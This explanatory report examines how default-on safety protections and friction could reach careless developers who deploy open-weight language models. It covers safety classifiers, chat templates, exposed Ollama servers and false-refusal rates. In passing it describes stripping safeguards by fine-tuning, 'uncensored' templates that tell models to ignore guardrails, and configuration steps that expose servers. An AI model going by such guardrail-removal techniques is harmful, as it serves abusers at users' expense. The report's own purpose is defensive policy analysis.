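# Safe defaults and friction as ways to reach careless but not hostile AI developers

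## Who are careless but not hostile AI developers, and how could a default reach them?

Many public chatbots run on models that the companies offering them did not train. A developer takes a finished language model, adapts it and connects it to a website or an app. The developer inherits settings that other people chose, some of which affect whether the product will help a visitor write a scam or give a dangerous answer to someone in distress. Safe defaults and friction are two ways to make products built like this safer. A default is the setting that applies when the developer doesn't choose one. Friction is effort, delay or interruption before a choice, such as a warning, a form or an extra flag on a command.

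A hypothetical company of twelve people sells booking software to hair salons. Two of its engineers download an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. They fine-tune it, meaning they train the finished model further on their own data, using eighteen thousand old support tickets so that it picks up the product's vocabulary. Then they rent a server, put a chat box on the help page and go back to their other work. Nobody at the company is against safety measures. The subject never came up, so the engineers checked that the bot could explain a refund but not how it responds when a teenager writes about self-harm or a visitor asks for a phishing email.

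The company is invented, but the shortcut is plausible. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a supply-chain risk in which organisations reuse such models without repeating the original safety work.

### Three groups of developers

Some developers seek out protection. A bank's chatbot team will probably read the documentation, install a filter and test it, so a safe default saves them only a little time. Hostile developers will work to remove protection, and with an open-weight model they can. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on 100 malicious examples, and the model kept its other abilities. A safe default will not stop someone prepared to do that.

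Careless developers fall between them. They build or adapt AI systems and don't seek out safety measures, but they would keep a protection that didn't get in anyone's way. The two salon-software engineers are in this group.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It is the proceedings of a 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University. It compares a system built to do harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can misuse or simply handle badly. It also describes a category of "inappropriate deployments", where someone releases an immature system or misunderstands how the model behaves, and attributes many of these to a lack of due diligence rather than abuse.

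Developers can be careless even when they know the risks. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners who build software on other people's models, surveyed 86 more, and compared their concerns with 874 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The practitioners were generally well aware of possible failures, but their practices were often inadequate, especially in the early stages of preparing a project and picking a model. Their main complaint was a lack of concrete guidance, and they also cited poor documentation and gaps in knowledge. The study covers many kinds of failure, including biased outputs and leaked data, so it is only indirect evidence about harmful requests. People who agree to an hour's interview about AI failures are also likely to care more than average, so the careless group may be larger than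 this sample suggests. A default might help developers who know about a risk and don't object to reducing it, but never get round to it.

Behavioural research gives a further reason to expect defaults to influence careless developers most. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by researchers who had pooled the existing studies, reports that defaults tend to sway people more when they care less about the choice. Its example is the search engine in a web browser, which few people feel strongly about and for which Google paid Mozilla and Apple billions of dollars to be the pre-set option. Defaults do less on environmental questions, where people hold strong and opposed views. *Nudges That Fail* (Sunstein, 2016) lists strong prior preferences as one of two main reasons why default rules fail. Careless developers have weak preferences about safety, while safety-seekers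 and hostile developers have strong ones in opposite directions.

Careless developers have weak preferences about safety, but they care a great deal about whether their product works. Suppose a filter blocks a salon owner who writes that the highlights went wrong and her client is going to kill her. This is a false refusal, meaning that the model or its filter turned down a harmless request. After a few such complaints, the engineers will look for a way to turn the filter off, and while they do, they behave much as a hostile developer would. So whether developers belong in the careless but not hostile group depends partly on how good the protection is. The claim that careless developers keep protections therefore applies only to protections of a certain quality.

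### What the team inherits

The salon company made few deliberate choices about its chatbot's behaviour. Other people had made several for it.

The earliest default is the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Model makers typically do this before release. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two common methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers of the kind human raters prefer, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Safety training changes the model's parameters, so a team that downloads the model gets its effects too, unless they choose the base version, which many makers also publish without this training.

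The developer next needs a fine-tuning script, the code that feeds the support tickets to the model. Small teams tend to copy one from a tutorial or a library's examples, and it normally trains on whatever file the developer supplies. Unless the script's author included examples of refusals, the model trains on eighteen thousand support tickets and nothing else. Even harmless training data can weaken safety training, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes in its review of earlier experiments.

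A language model reads one continuous run of text, so the chat template, which is code shipped with the model, joins a conversation's messages together and adds markers to show who wrote what. The template can also insert a system prompt, meaning instructions placed before the user's message that steer the model's behaviour. If the model's maker included a default system prompt in the template, it may precede every customer's question without the team using the model knowing. The default typically disappears once the engineers write their own system prompt, even if theirs only gives the bot a name and a cheerful personality.

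The team also needs an inference server, such as vLLM or Ollama, which runs the model and answers requests to it. Its settings control things like how long a reply can be and which template applies. The server is also a natural place to check the text going in and coming out, for example with a safety classifier (also called a guard model), a separate model that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. If the server has no such check, the developer has to build one or go without.

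The last layer is the hosting service. If the company had paid for access to a closed model over the internet instead of renting a bare machine, it would probably have received some filtering too. According to François and colleagues, most closed models that companies serve this way include built-in mechanisms such as content filters on input and output, while developers who use open models face many overlapping tools that often do not work together. That raises the time and cost of adding protection. The same two engineers, with no more interest in the subject, could therefore end up with a filtered or an unfiltered product depending on where they got their model. The next section covers which of these layers offer protection in today's popular tools.

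### Opt-in, default-on, and friction

An opt-in protection, such as a classifier offered on a download page, works only after the developer adds it or turns it on. A default-on protection, such as a filter that a hosting service applies to every account, works until the developer turns it off. Its retention is the share of developers who leave it on.

Safety training doesn't fit the second definition well because, although it is there from the start, a developer can weaken it by fine-tuning without deciding to. Retention usually measures a decision, and the developer may not have made one. A team could truthfully report that it had removed nothing and still be running a model that refuses much less than the one it downloaded.

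Defaults and friction often appear together and are easily confused. A default determines what happens if the developer does nothing, while friction makes an action harder. A filter that runs from the start and can be turned off by changing one line of configuration is a default with almost no friction. A form that everyone must fill in before downloading a model is friction, and it leaves no protection running afterwards. A host that filters all traffic and requires a written application to turn the filter off uses both. The two also fail with different developers. Having a filter on by default doesn't help once engineers have decided to switch it off, and a stern warning beside the off switch has no effect on a team that never opens that page.

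### Why people leave defaults alone

Behavioural researchers usually give three reasons why defaults work. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call them ease, endorsement and endowment, following an earlier framework.

Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it, and people may only ask whether the pre-set option is good enough without comparing it with the others. Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. For the salon engineers, that would be the model's maker, who presumably knows more about the model than they do. This effect weakens when people distrust the source, so a filter that seems designed to protect the vendor's reputation may have less influence. Endowment means that people judge alternatives against the pre-set option, and giving up something they already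 have feels like a loss.

Jachimowicz and colleagues examined which of these reasons might explain the effects of defaults. They had two trained coders rate 58 sets of results, from studies comparing opt-in with opt-out choices, for how strongly each design seemed to trigger each reason. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or more endowment, although the endowment result became marginal under a stricter statistical check. Ease made no detectable difference (coefficient −0.05, p = 0.75).

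That is weaker evidence than it seems against protecting users by making the unsafe option harder to choose. The researchers warn that the ratings were noisy and that the experiments hardly varied how difficult it was to switch. Real policies do vary this, as when Chile stopped letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box at identity card renewal and began requiring a notarised statement. The pooled studies included no change like that, so they leave the effect of friction mostly untested. Separate evidence addresses how large default effects are and whether they hold for software developers.

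The framework is also difficult to apply to AI tools because endorsement and endowment seem to require that people notice the default. A participant who sees a ticked box can take it as advice, but the salon engineers may never learn that their chat template contains a system prompt. A silent default would work only through inattention. It might last longer than a visible one because nobody thinks to question it, but the engineers would also feel no loss in deleting it.

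### The claim and what would count against it

Meta, which makes the open-weight Llama models, was an early example of a company hoping that more developers would adopt protections if they were convenient. On 7 December 2023 it launched a set of safety tools called Purple Llama. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) recommended that developers check and filter all inputs to and outputs from a language model, following guidelines suited to the application. To support this, Meta released Llama Guard, a safety classifier it described as "optimized for ease of deployment", and said it ultimately wanted "to make it easier to adopt best practices". People had already downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times, so the audience was large.

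Llama Guard was nonetheless opt-in, since developers had to obtain a second model and connect it. Ease of deployment helps a team that has already decided to filter, but the salon engineers had not made that decision and may never have heard of Llama Guard.

The claim worth testing therefore goes further than Meta's. Its strongest form is that if a protection is on from the moment a developer installs a model or tool, rarely gets in the way, and takes a deliberate act to remove, then most careless developers will keep it without needing to be persuaded, and their finished systems will do less harm than if the protection had been opt-in.

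Making a protection default-on could achieve little if careless developers remove it, would have added it anyway, or run systems in which it prevents few harmful replies. Let *r* be the share of these developers who keep the protection when it is on by default, *a* the share who would add it if it were opt-in, and *e* the fraction of harmful replies it prevents in their systems. If those systems all receive similar traffic, the gain from switching to default-on is roughly (*r* − *a*) × *e*. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% keep the protection, 10% would add it themselves, and it stops half of harmful replies. The default-on version then prevents 40% of the harmful replies that the group's systems would give with no protection, and the opt-in version prevents 5%, a gain of 35 percentage points.

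The claim would fail most directly if few developers kept the default, and protective defaults have failed this way before. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) studied an American rule that set a protective default for overdraft coverage on bank accounts, and found that firms could undermine each of the mechanisms that normally make defaults stick. Willis concluded that protective defaults fail when motivated firms oppose them, when those firms have access to the people affected, when the decision is confusing, or when people are unsure what they want. Careless developers are arguably unsure what they want by definition, and the settings of AI tools can be confusing. It is less clear whether anyone would oppose a safe default in AI tools as the banks did. A company might do so by advertising that its rival tool refuses less, and a popular tutorial might have the same effect if its first step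 disables the filter. Sunstein calls this sort of opposing influence a "counternudge".

If simpler tools alone led most careless developers to add protection, that would be good news, but it would count against the claim. Meta's approach would have been enough, and turning protection on by default would gain little.

The protection might also fail when it is needed, for instance because fine-tuning weakened it before customers arrived. Outsiders cannot easily check this from what model makers publish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open models released in 2025. For six of them, it described at least briefly how the makers had curated the training data, but it generally did not report on resistance to tampering or tests of it.

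The arithmetic is also accurate only if the developers who keep a protection resemble those who drop it. Willis argues that the people who opt out of a protective default may be the ones it would have helped most. Among AI developers, these might be the teams whose users discuss violence, drugs or sex for legitimate reasons, since they would run into the most false refusals. An 80% retention rate would then overstate the benefit, because the other 20% would include many of the systems most likely to give a harmful reply.

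## What protection does a developer get without asking, and how many add more?

The salon company's two engineers could have added a free safety filter to their chatbot, since several companies offer one, but they would have had to find it, connect it and decide what it should do. How much a default-on filter could achieve depends on the share of developers who already do all this unprompted, which the previous section called *a*. Product documentation shows fairly clearly what protection developers get if they do nothing. There is much less evidence on *a*, and some figures that seem to measure it actually measure something else.

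### What comes with an open model

Most large makers of open models also publish a safety classifier. The classifier often shares the model's name, as with Llama and Llama Guard, but developers have to download it separately. Meta's *Llama Protections*, a page for developers who want safeguards, links separately to the protection models and to a GitHub example of how to attach them.

In Hugging Face's guide to Llama Guard 4, the developer's own program loads the classifier, converts the conversation into the form it reads, runs it and interprets the result. For Llama Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller model that looks for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, the example is three lines long.

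Three lines of code wouldn't deter anyone who wanted the classifier, but the salon engineers would also have to find memory for it on the rented server, choose where in the product to run it, write what the customer sees when it flags a message, and decide whether the chatbot should keep answering if the classifier crashes. None of this is especially hard, but it comes after the chatbot works, when the engineers have gone back to their other jobs.

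Like Meta, other makers release their safety models as separate downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard as companion safety models released alongside their makers' main models. Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are also separate downloads.

Meta leaves developers to connect a filter themselves, arguing that "there is no one-size-fits-all guardrail detection to prevent all risks" and that each team should write guidelines for its own use and audience. This is a fair reason to let developers choose the final settings, since a filter tuned for a children's tutor would not suit a crime novelist. It is a weaker reason to start them with no filter, because they can adjust or remove a general-purpose one. Microsoft gives customers of its Azure cloud service such a filter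 from the start.

Memory is probably the bigger obstacle to a default-on classifier for models that run on a developer's own machine. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model designed for a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics card. A model of that size would normally need more than 55 gigabytes of memory, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), and Meta compressed Muse Glimmer to under 20. A default-on classifier would take up some of the memory that compression freed.

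Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced that the model worked from its first day with transformers, llama.cpp and vLLM, three widely used tools for running open models. On safety, Meta said it had evaluated the model against its own framework for open-weight releases. Such an evaluation can lead a company to hold a model back or train it further, but it doesn't put a running safeguard in the salon's chat box.

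### What is active after a plain install

The table shows which protections each product applies by default. It covers only those that check text or limit who can reach the model, not safety training. The entries for vLLM, Llama Stack and the three hosted services describe how those products worked in 2025. Vendors often change these settings, so a team that relies on one should check its current state.

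| Product | Protection offered | State on install | Step needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, separate classifiers | Absent | Download a classifier and call it from the product's code |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-safeguard, a separate classifier | Absent | Same as for Llama |
| Gemma (Google) | ShieldGemma, a separate classifier | Absent | Same as for Llama |
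| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Qwen3Guard, a separate classifier | Absent | Same as for Llama |
| Granite (IBM) | Granite Guardian, a separate classifier | Absent | Same as for Llama |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Meta's safety evaluation before release | Finished before the download; adds no running check | None: the evaluation has no setting |
| vLLM | No content filter of its own | Messages go to the model unchecked | Run a classifier before and after the model |
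| Ollama, ordinary install | Accepts requests only from the same computer; has no login | On | Set one variable, `OLLAMA_HOST` |
| Ollama, container image | None beyond Docker's closed ports | Listens on every connection; the official start command opens the port | Add `127.0.0.1` to the start command to keep the server private |
| llama.cpp server | Accepts requests only from the same computer | On in an ordinary install; the container image listens on every connection | Set the host address |
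| Llama Stack (Meta) | A standard way to call safety checks, which it calls shields | No check runs until the developer registers one | Register a shield and name it in the application |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Filter on prompts and replies | On | Adjust the levels in the settings; switching it off fully requires Microsoft's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | Guardrails, a configurable filter | Off | Create a guardrail and attach it to requests |
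| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Free classifier that labels text | Off, because it is separate from ordinary requests | Send it the text and act on the label |

For all five open models with a named classifier, "bundled" means that the maker released the classifier with the model but left developers to connect it. The protective defaults in the inference servers Ollama and llama.cpp control which computers can reach the model and don't affect what it writes.

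Hosted services differ more. A team that picks Azure gets a content filter without asking and needs permission to remove it completely, so Microsoft combines a default with friction. A team on Bedrock has to build its own guardrail. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but it does nothing until a developer writes code to call it.

François and colleagues reported that most closed models come with built-in filtering. This is compatible with the table, because a provider can run checks inside its own service. Developers never see or configure these checks, so they often can't tell from the settings page how much protection they have.

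### What model makers document

As the previous section noted, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found at least a brief account of safety-minded data curation in the documentation of six of ten popular models. The reviewers ranked organisations by their total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded 2025 model. They looked for five kinds of safeguard and graded each by how much space it received.

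Model makers varied in how much they wrote about data curation. IBM's documents for Granite-3.3 had a section on it. Those for OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 each had a paragraph, although some of these paragraphs were about safety fine-tuning, which comes later in the process. Those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5 did not mention it.

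Only OpenAI reported, in a separate paper on gpt-oss, testing what happens when someone deliberately trains its model to behave harmfully. None of the ten makers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies after release. The reviewers also read the documentation of image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, and found mentions of curating data for safety only for FLUX and Wan2.x.

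The reviewers note that a gap in the documentation doesn't prove that a company did nothing. They suggest that makers may not use these techniques, may use them without reporting it, or may be waiting for methods that work.

The review left content filters and companion classifiers out of its comparison, partly because anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially disable them. That makes sense if the worry is hostile developers, but it excludes the tool that might help most with careless ones, because ease of removal hardly matters if they don't want to remove the filter.

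### Counting the developers who add a filter

One could estimate *a* by dividing a classifier's monthly Hugging Face downloads by those of the model it accompanies, but the result could be misleading. The review put gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, at more than 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-safeguard had 30,000 in the same month, an invented figure, the ratio would be about 1%, but that wouldn't establish that 1% of gpt-oss developers run the filter.

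The true share could be far from 1% in either direction. One company may download the model thousands of times because its servers fetch it again every time they start, while another downloads it once and runs it for a year. A developer may protect gpt-oss with Llama Guard, and someone who filters a closed model adds to a classifier's download count without running an open model. Researchers who compare classifiers download all of them. Many of the 3 million downloads presumably went to experiments that no customer used, where a filter would have mattered little.

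Surveys avoid the problem of counting files, but they depend on who answers, and the volunteers in Gao and colleagues' study probably cared more than most developers. Searching public code for calls to a classifier would include developers who never fill in surveys, but it would miss the salon company, which, like most businesses, keeps its product code private.

Scanning the internet for running models gets closer to real deployments, and it doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own habits. But a scanner finds only models that strangers can contact directly, so it misses most products, which put the model behind a website.

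### What scanners found on 175,108 servers

In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported on a search for Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which continuously scans the internet. Both companies sell security products, so they have some interest in reporting large numbers.

Over 293 days, the scanners recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. About 30% were in China and just over 20% in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, a category that includes home broadband. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who finds one of these servers can use its models to write phishing emails while the owner pays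 for the electricity. Companies that host closed models employ teams to catch this kind of abuse, but a home server has no such team.

The total is much larger than the number of servers open at any one time. The 36% of hosts that appeared only once produced less than 1% of the observations, while the 13% (about 23,000) that appeared more than 100 times each produced nearly 76%. Internet providers also reassign home IP addresses, so one computer may count as several hosts over the 293 days.

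Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) is a useful check because it counted hosts on a single day in September 2025. It found 21,100, more than half in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts in that network ran 49 or more services at once, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security teams set up to attract attackers. Excluding every host with more than 45 services left about 10,600. SentinelLABS describes no similar step, so some of its 175,108 hosts may also be decoys.

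Censys then sent two harmless questions to every model on the remaining servers, and about 1,500 servers answered at least one. Timeouts may explain why some of the others didn't answer. The number of people who left a usable model open to the internet on a given day is therefore probably in the thousands, which is far below 175,108 but still large.

The replies offer a rare look at careless deployments. When asked for its instructions, one model replied, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Models can misreport their prompts, but this looks like the maker's default prompt, included in the chat template, and it contains nothing about safety. Many other models replied that their purpose was to help with psychology or mental health, where a missing filter could do real harm.

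SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, meaning that the model can ask other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS regards tool access combined with missing logins as the most severe risk it found. The 48% figure is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because a model's request does nothing unless a program supplies the tool and carries out the request. The scan can't show how many hosts have such a program.

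The hosts were scattered, but many ran the same models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or days online, and 48% of hosts used the same compressed file format. A protection that Meta, Alibaba and Google shipped inside the model or its template would therefore reach a large share of these machines without extra work by the owners. It would do so only as owners installed new versions, because the companies cannot update a model that is already on someone's disk. Warning the owners individually would be difficult, since SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts.

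The rankings don't show how many hosts ran a safety classifier, because Llama Guard would be counted as a Llama model and ShieldGemma as a Gemma model. The fifth most common family is Nomic-Bert, a set of small models that turn text into numbers for searching documents. Developers typically run one beside a chat model, so evidently many people will install a second model when their product needs it to work.

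### Why 201 is not a count of hostile developers

At least 201 of the 175,108 hosts, or about 0.1%, ran a standardised "uncensored" prompt template, which instructs the model to ignore its safety guardrails. This percentage is not the share of developers who are hostile.

The researchers call 201 a lower bound. They could see a prompt only when the server included it in its responses, so they did not count hosts that kept their instructions private. They also searched for known, standard templates, so they would have missed an owner who wrote new instructions with the same effect. A prompt search also would not find models whose safety training someone had removed by fine-tuning, since those need no special instructions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the number of open text models modified this way in the thousands.

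The 0.1% is also a poor guide because its denominator should be the number of hosts that showed a system prompt, which SentinelLABS did not report. If that number were, hypothetically, 2,000, then 201 would be about 10% of the prompts the researchers could read.

Even a complete count of uncensored templates would not separate hostile developers from careless ones. Some owners will have chosen such a template deliberately, perhaps to write horror fiction or malware. Others may have downloaded a popular packaged model that happened to include one. In a few cases, a stranger may have installed it. *Probllama*, a 2024 report by the security company Wiz on an Ollama vulnerability, points out that anyone who can connect to an exposed server can modify its models.

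### Is Ollama private by default?

Who can reach an Ollama server by default depends on how Ollama was installed, so published descriptions differ. SentinelLABS describes a server that only its own computer can reach, as does the security company Elastic in *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*. Wiz describes Ollama in containers as publicly exposed.

According to Ollama's documentation, the server in an ordinary install binds to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself, so requests from any other machine fail. Changing the `OLLAMA_HOST` variable to 0.0.0.0, which stands for all of the machine's network connections, lets other machines reach the server.

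A container, usually run with Docker, packages a program with everything it needs and runs it in isolation. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so a server that listened only there would be unreachable even from the computer running it. Ollama's Docker image therefore listens on 0.0.0.0, as Wiz found. This alone doesn't expose the server, because Docker keeps a container's ports closed until the user publishes them.

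However, Ollama's official start command includes the option `-p 11434:11434`, which publishes the port. Docker warns in its manual that publishing ports is "insecure by default" because it makes them available to the outside world as well as to the host. Using `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead would keep the server private. A developer who runs the official command on a rented server with a public address and no firewall blocking the port puts the model on the internet without changing any settings.

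SentinelLABS attributes the exposure to a single configuration change, which is correct for an ordinary install. But it did not report how many of the hosts it found ran in containers, so its scan can't show how many owners changed the default and how many never had it.

The owners who changed the default usually had a good reason. Suppose the salon company keeps its website on one server and Ollama on another with a graphics card. The first time the website sends a question, the connection fails. centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from a German hosting company, opens with this problem and explains that one variable, `OLLAMA_HOST`, fixes it. Ollama's documentation even uses setting this variable to 0.0.0.0 as its example of how to set any variable on a Mac or on Linux. Once the engineers make the change, the chatbot answers and they have no reason to think about the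 setting again.

Ollama has no login, so opening it to a website's server can open it to everyone. Wiz recommends putting another program in front of it to ask for a password, and centron's tutorial explains how to lock the server down. But Ollama's own example, which uses the web server Nginx, only forwards requests without asking for a password, so a developer who copies it gets a working connection but no added protection.

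The scans don't show what share of people keep the local-only default, because scanners can detect only the servers that have dropped it. That share could be high. Wiz reported hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads of the container image alone in 2024, so the 10,600 servers that Censys found may be a small minority of installations.

Even if most users kept the default, though, that would be less reassuring than it sounds. People who use Ollama alone on a laptop can keep it indefinitely because it never gets in their way. It blocks people who build products for others, and theirs are the models that strangers use.

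A protection meant for the salon engineers would have to still work once they put the server on a network. Ollama could, for example, generate a password the first time somebody opened the server to other machines. The engineers would copy it into the website's settings in a minute or so, and a stranger who found the server would get an error message.

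## How does a bundled safety classifier work, and what does leaving it on cost?

A password would keep strangers off the salon company's Ollama server, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot's visitors from asking for harmful things, or the model from answering them badly. A safety classifier checks both the visitors' messages and the model's replies. Whether careless developers would leave one running depends on how often it blocks harmless messages and how much of their hardware it uses.

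### One request, step by step

Suppose a visitor asks the salon chatbot to write a text message that pretends to come from a salon and tells clients to re-enter their card details. If the classifier is on, the company's program first copies the request into a longer prompt and sends that to the classifier, instead of sending the request straight to the chatbot's model.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the four parts of this prompt, in order: the task, which is to look for unsafe content in the user's messages; a numbered list of hazard categories, with a plain description of what is and isn't acceptable in each; the conversation; and the format of the answer. The classifier is itself a language model, in this case Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on 13,997 labelled prompts and replies.

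The classifier outputs a line of text that reads "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. For the fake salon message, the current version of Llama Guard should return "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes such as scams. The company's program must then act on this output for the message to be blocked.

Before a language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every possible token a probability. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token also serves as the classifier's score for the message. If that score is 0.62 for the salon owner who writes that her client is going to kill her over the highlights, a program that takes the likelier word blocks her message, while one that blocks only above 0.8 lets it through. Raising the threshold reduces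 false refusals but lets more harmful messages pass.

Developers who copy the standard example won't see this score. Meta's sample code for the current version, which NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces, prints only the words. A team that wants a different threshold has to know that the probability exists and write code to extract it.

If the request passes, the chatbot replies, and the program can run the classifier again with its instructions reworded to cover the chatbot's messages. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The question is harmless, but the reply belongs under criminal planning.

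Checking requests stops harmful ones before the chatbot processes them. Checking replies lets the chatbot refuse on its own, so the classifier steps in only when the reply itself is harmful. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests cut safety violations more than checking replies did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. Checking replies causes a delay in a chat box that displays words as the model produces them, because the classifier has to hold the text back until it has checked it.

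### Llama Guard 4 and classifiers that read your policy

Meta released Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text, in April 2025. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a larger chat model, by cutting away most of it and fine-tuning the rest. Thirteen of its fourteen categories follow a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They include violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy, hate, self-harm and sexual content. Meta added the fourteenth, which covers the abuse of tools that run code.

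In the sample code for Llama Guard 4, the developer supplies only the message, and the classifier's chat template adds the category list. Teams have to opt in to using the classifier, but those that do get a default policy.

gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight classifier, has no such default. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper that introduces another guard model, describes it as coming in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters that follow whatever written policy the developer supplies. The salon company could write that the chatbot may discuss allergic reactions to hair dye but must never reveal another client's appointments. The *AprielGuard* researchers had to write a policy of their own before they could test it at all. That suits a team with rules to enforce. A careless team has written no rules, so it would have nothing to switch on.

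Llama Guard can also follow a different list of categories, although its training favours Meta's. Inan and colleagues tested the original version on OpenAI's moderation dataset, using a measure that summarises accuracy over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. It scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples for each category.

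Classifiers that write out their reasoning before the label seem to adapt better to new rules. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning. They compared the versions by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. They reported that reasoning raised the average F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard safety tests and from 0.845 to 0.878 on tests with custom policies. All three work at NVIDIA, which publishes its own guard models.

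### Where the check can sit

The classifier probably runs most often in the application code, the program behind the chat box. Libraries make this fairly easy. *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for its any-guardrail library, describes a function that takes a message, runs the classifier and returns whether the message is valid.

Even a developer who opts in to protection by installing such a library may get a weak version of it if they keep the defaults. The library deliberately omits Llama Guard 4, because the package doesn't include the image-processing software that model needs. It offers Llama Guard 3 instead, and the default appears to be the 1-billion-parameter version, since Mozilla.ai lists that version's licence for the default model. The 8-billion-parameter version does much better in at least one comparison. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measured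 an F1 of 73% for it on user prompts, against 48% for the smaller one.

The inference server could also run the check, applying it to every request from any application. vLLM can run Llama Guard 4 with one command, but it runs it as a separate model and doesn't connect it to the chatbot. A server could use less compute by running a probe, a small scoring function that looks for harmful intent in the numbers the chatbot's model computes while reading a message. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that its probe adds about 4 milliseconds of delay. Someone would probably have to train a probe for each chat model, and it's unclear how well one would work after a developer fine-tunes the model.

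The third place is a gateway, a program that passes requests on to one or more models. Large companies use gateways to apply the same rules to all their products. A twelve-person company is unlikely to run one, but a hosting service can run one for its customers, and Azure's built-in filter has much the same effect.

Careless developers would get a check built into the inference server or the host without doing anything, but they would get one in application code only if the tutorial they copied included it. A check inside the server would also cover strangers who contact the model directly, as they could on the exposed Ollama servers that the scanners found, whereas a classifier in the salon website's code would miss them.

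### What happens to 10,000 requests

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful messages it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. According to Meta's model card on Hugging Face, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% on English text.

If the salon chatbot receives 10,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful, the classifier blocks 69 of the 100 harmful requests and misses 31. It also blocks 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless requests, so only about 6% of the 1,158 requests it blocks are harmful.

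The imbalance comes more from the mix of traffic than from the classifier. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate blocks more harmless requests than there are harmful ones. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the classifier would catch about 7 harmful requests and block about 1,100 harmless ones.

| Classifier and source of its error rates | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,900 |
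|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, English (Meta's model card) | 69 | 1,089 |
| Llama Guard 4, seven other languages (Meta's model card) | 43 | 297 |
| PolyGuard-8B, English and Chinese (Wu and colleagues) | 90 | 902 |

PolyGuard, a classifier from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, made the most balanced errors on user prompts in Wu and colleagues' comparison. It catches 21 more harmful requests in English than Llama Guard 4 does, but would still block about 900 harmless ones.

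Real customers would probably see fewer false refusals than the first row implies, because harmless examples in a safety test often resemble harmful ones, unlike a request such as "can I move my haircut to Thursday?" Meta measured its rates on chatbot replies, not requests, and averaged them over 13 categories with equal weight. The test data is Meta's own, and NVIDIA lists its properties as undisclosed.

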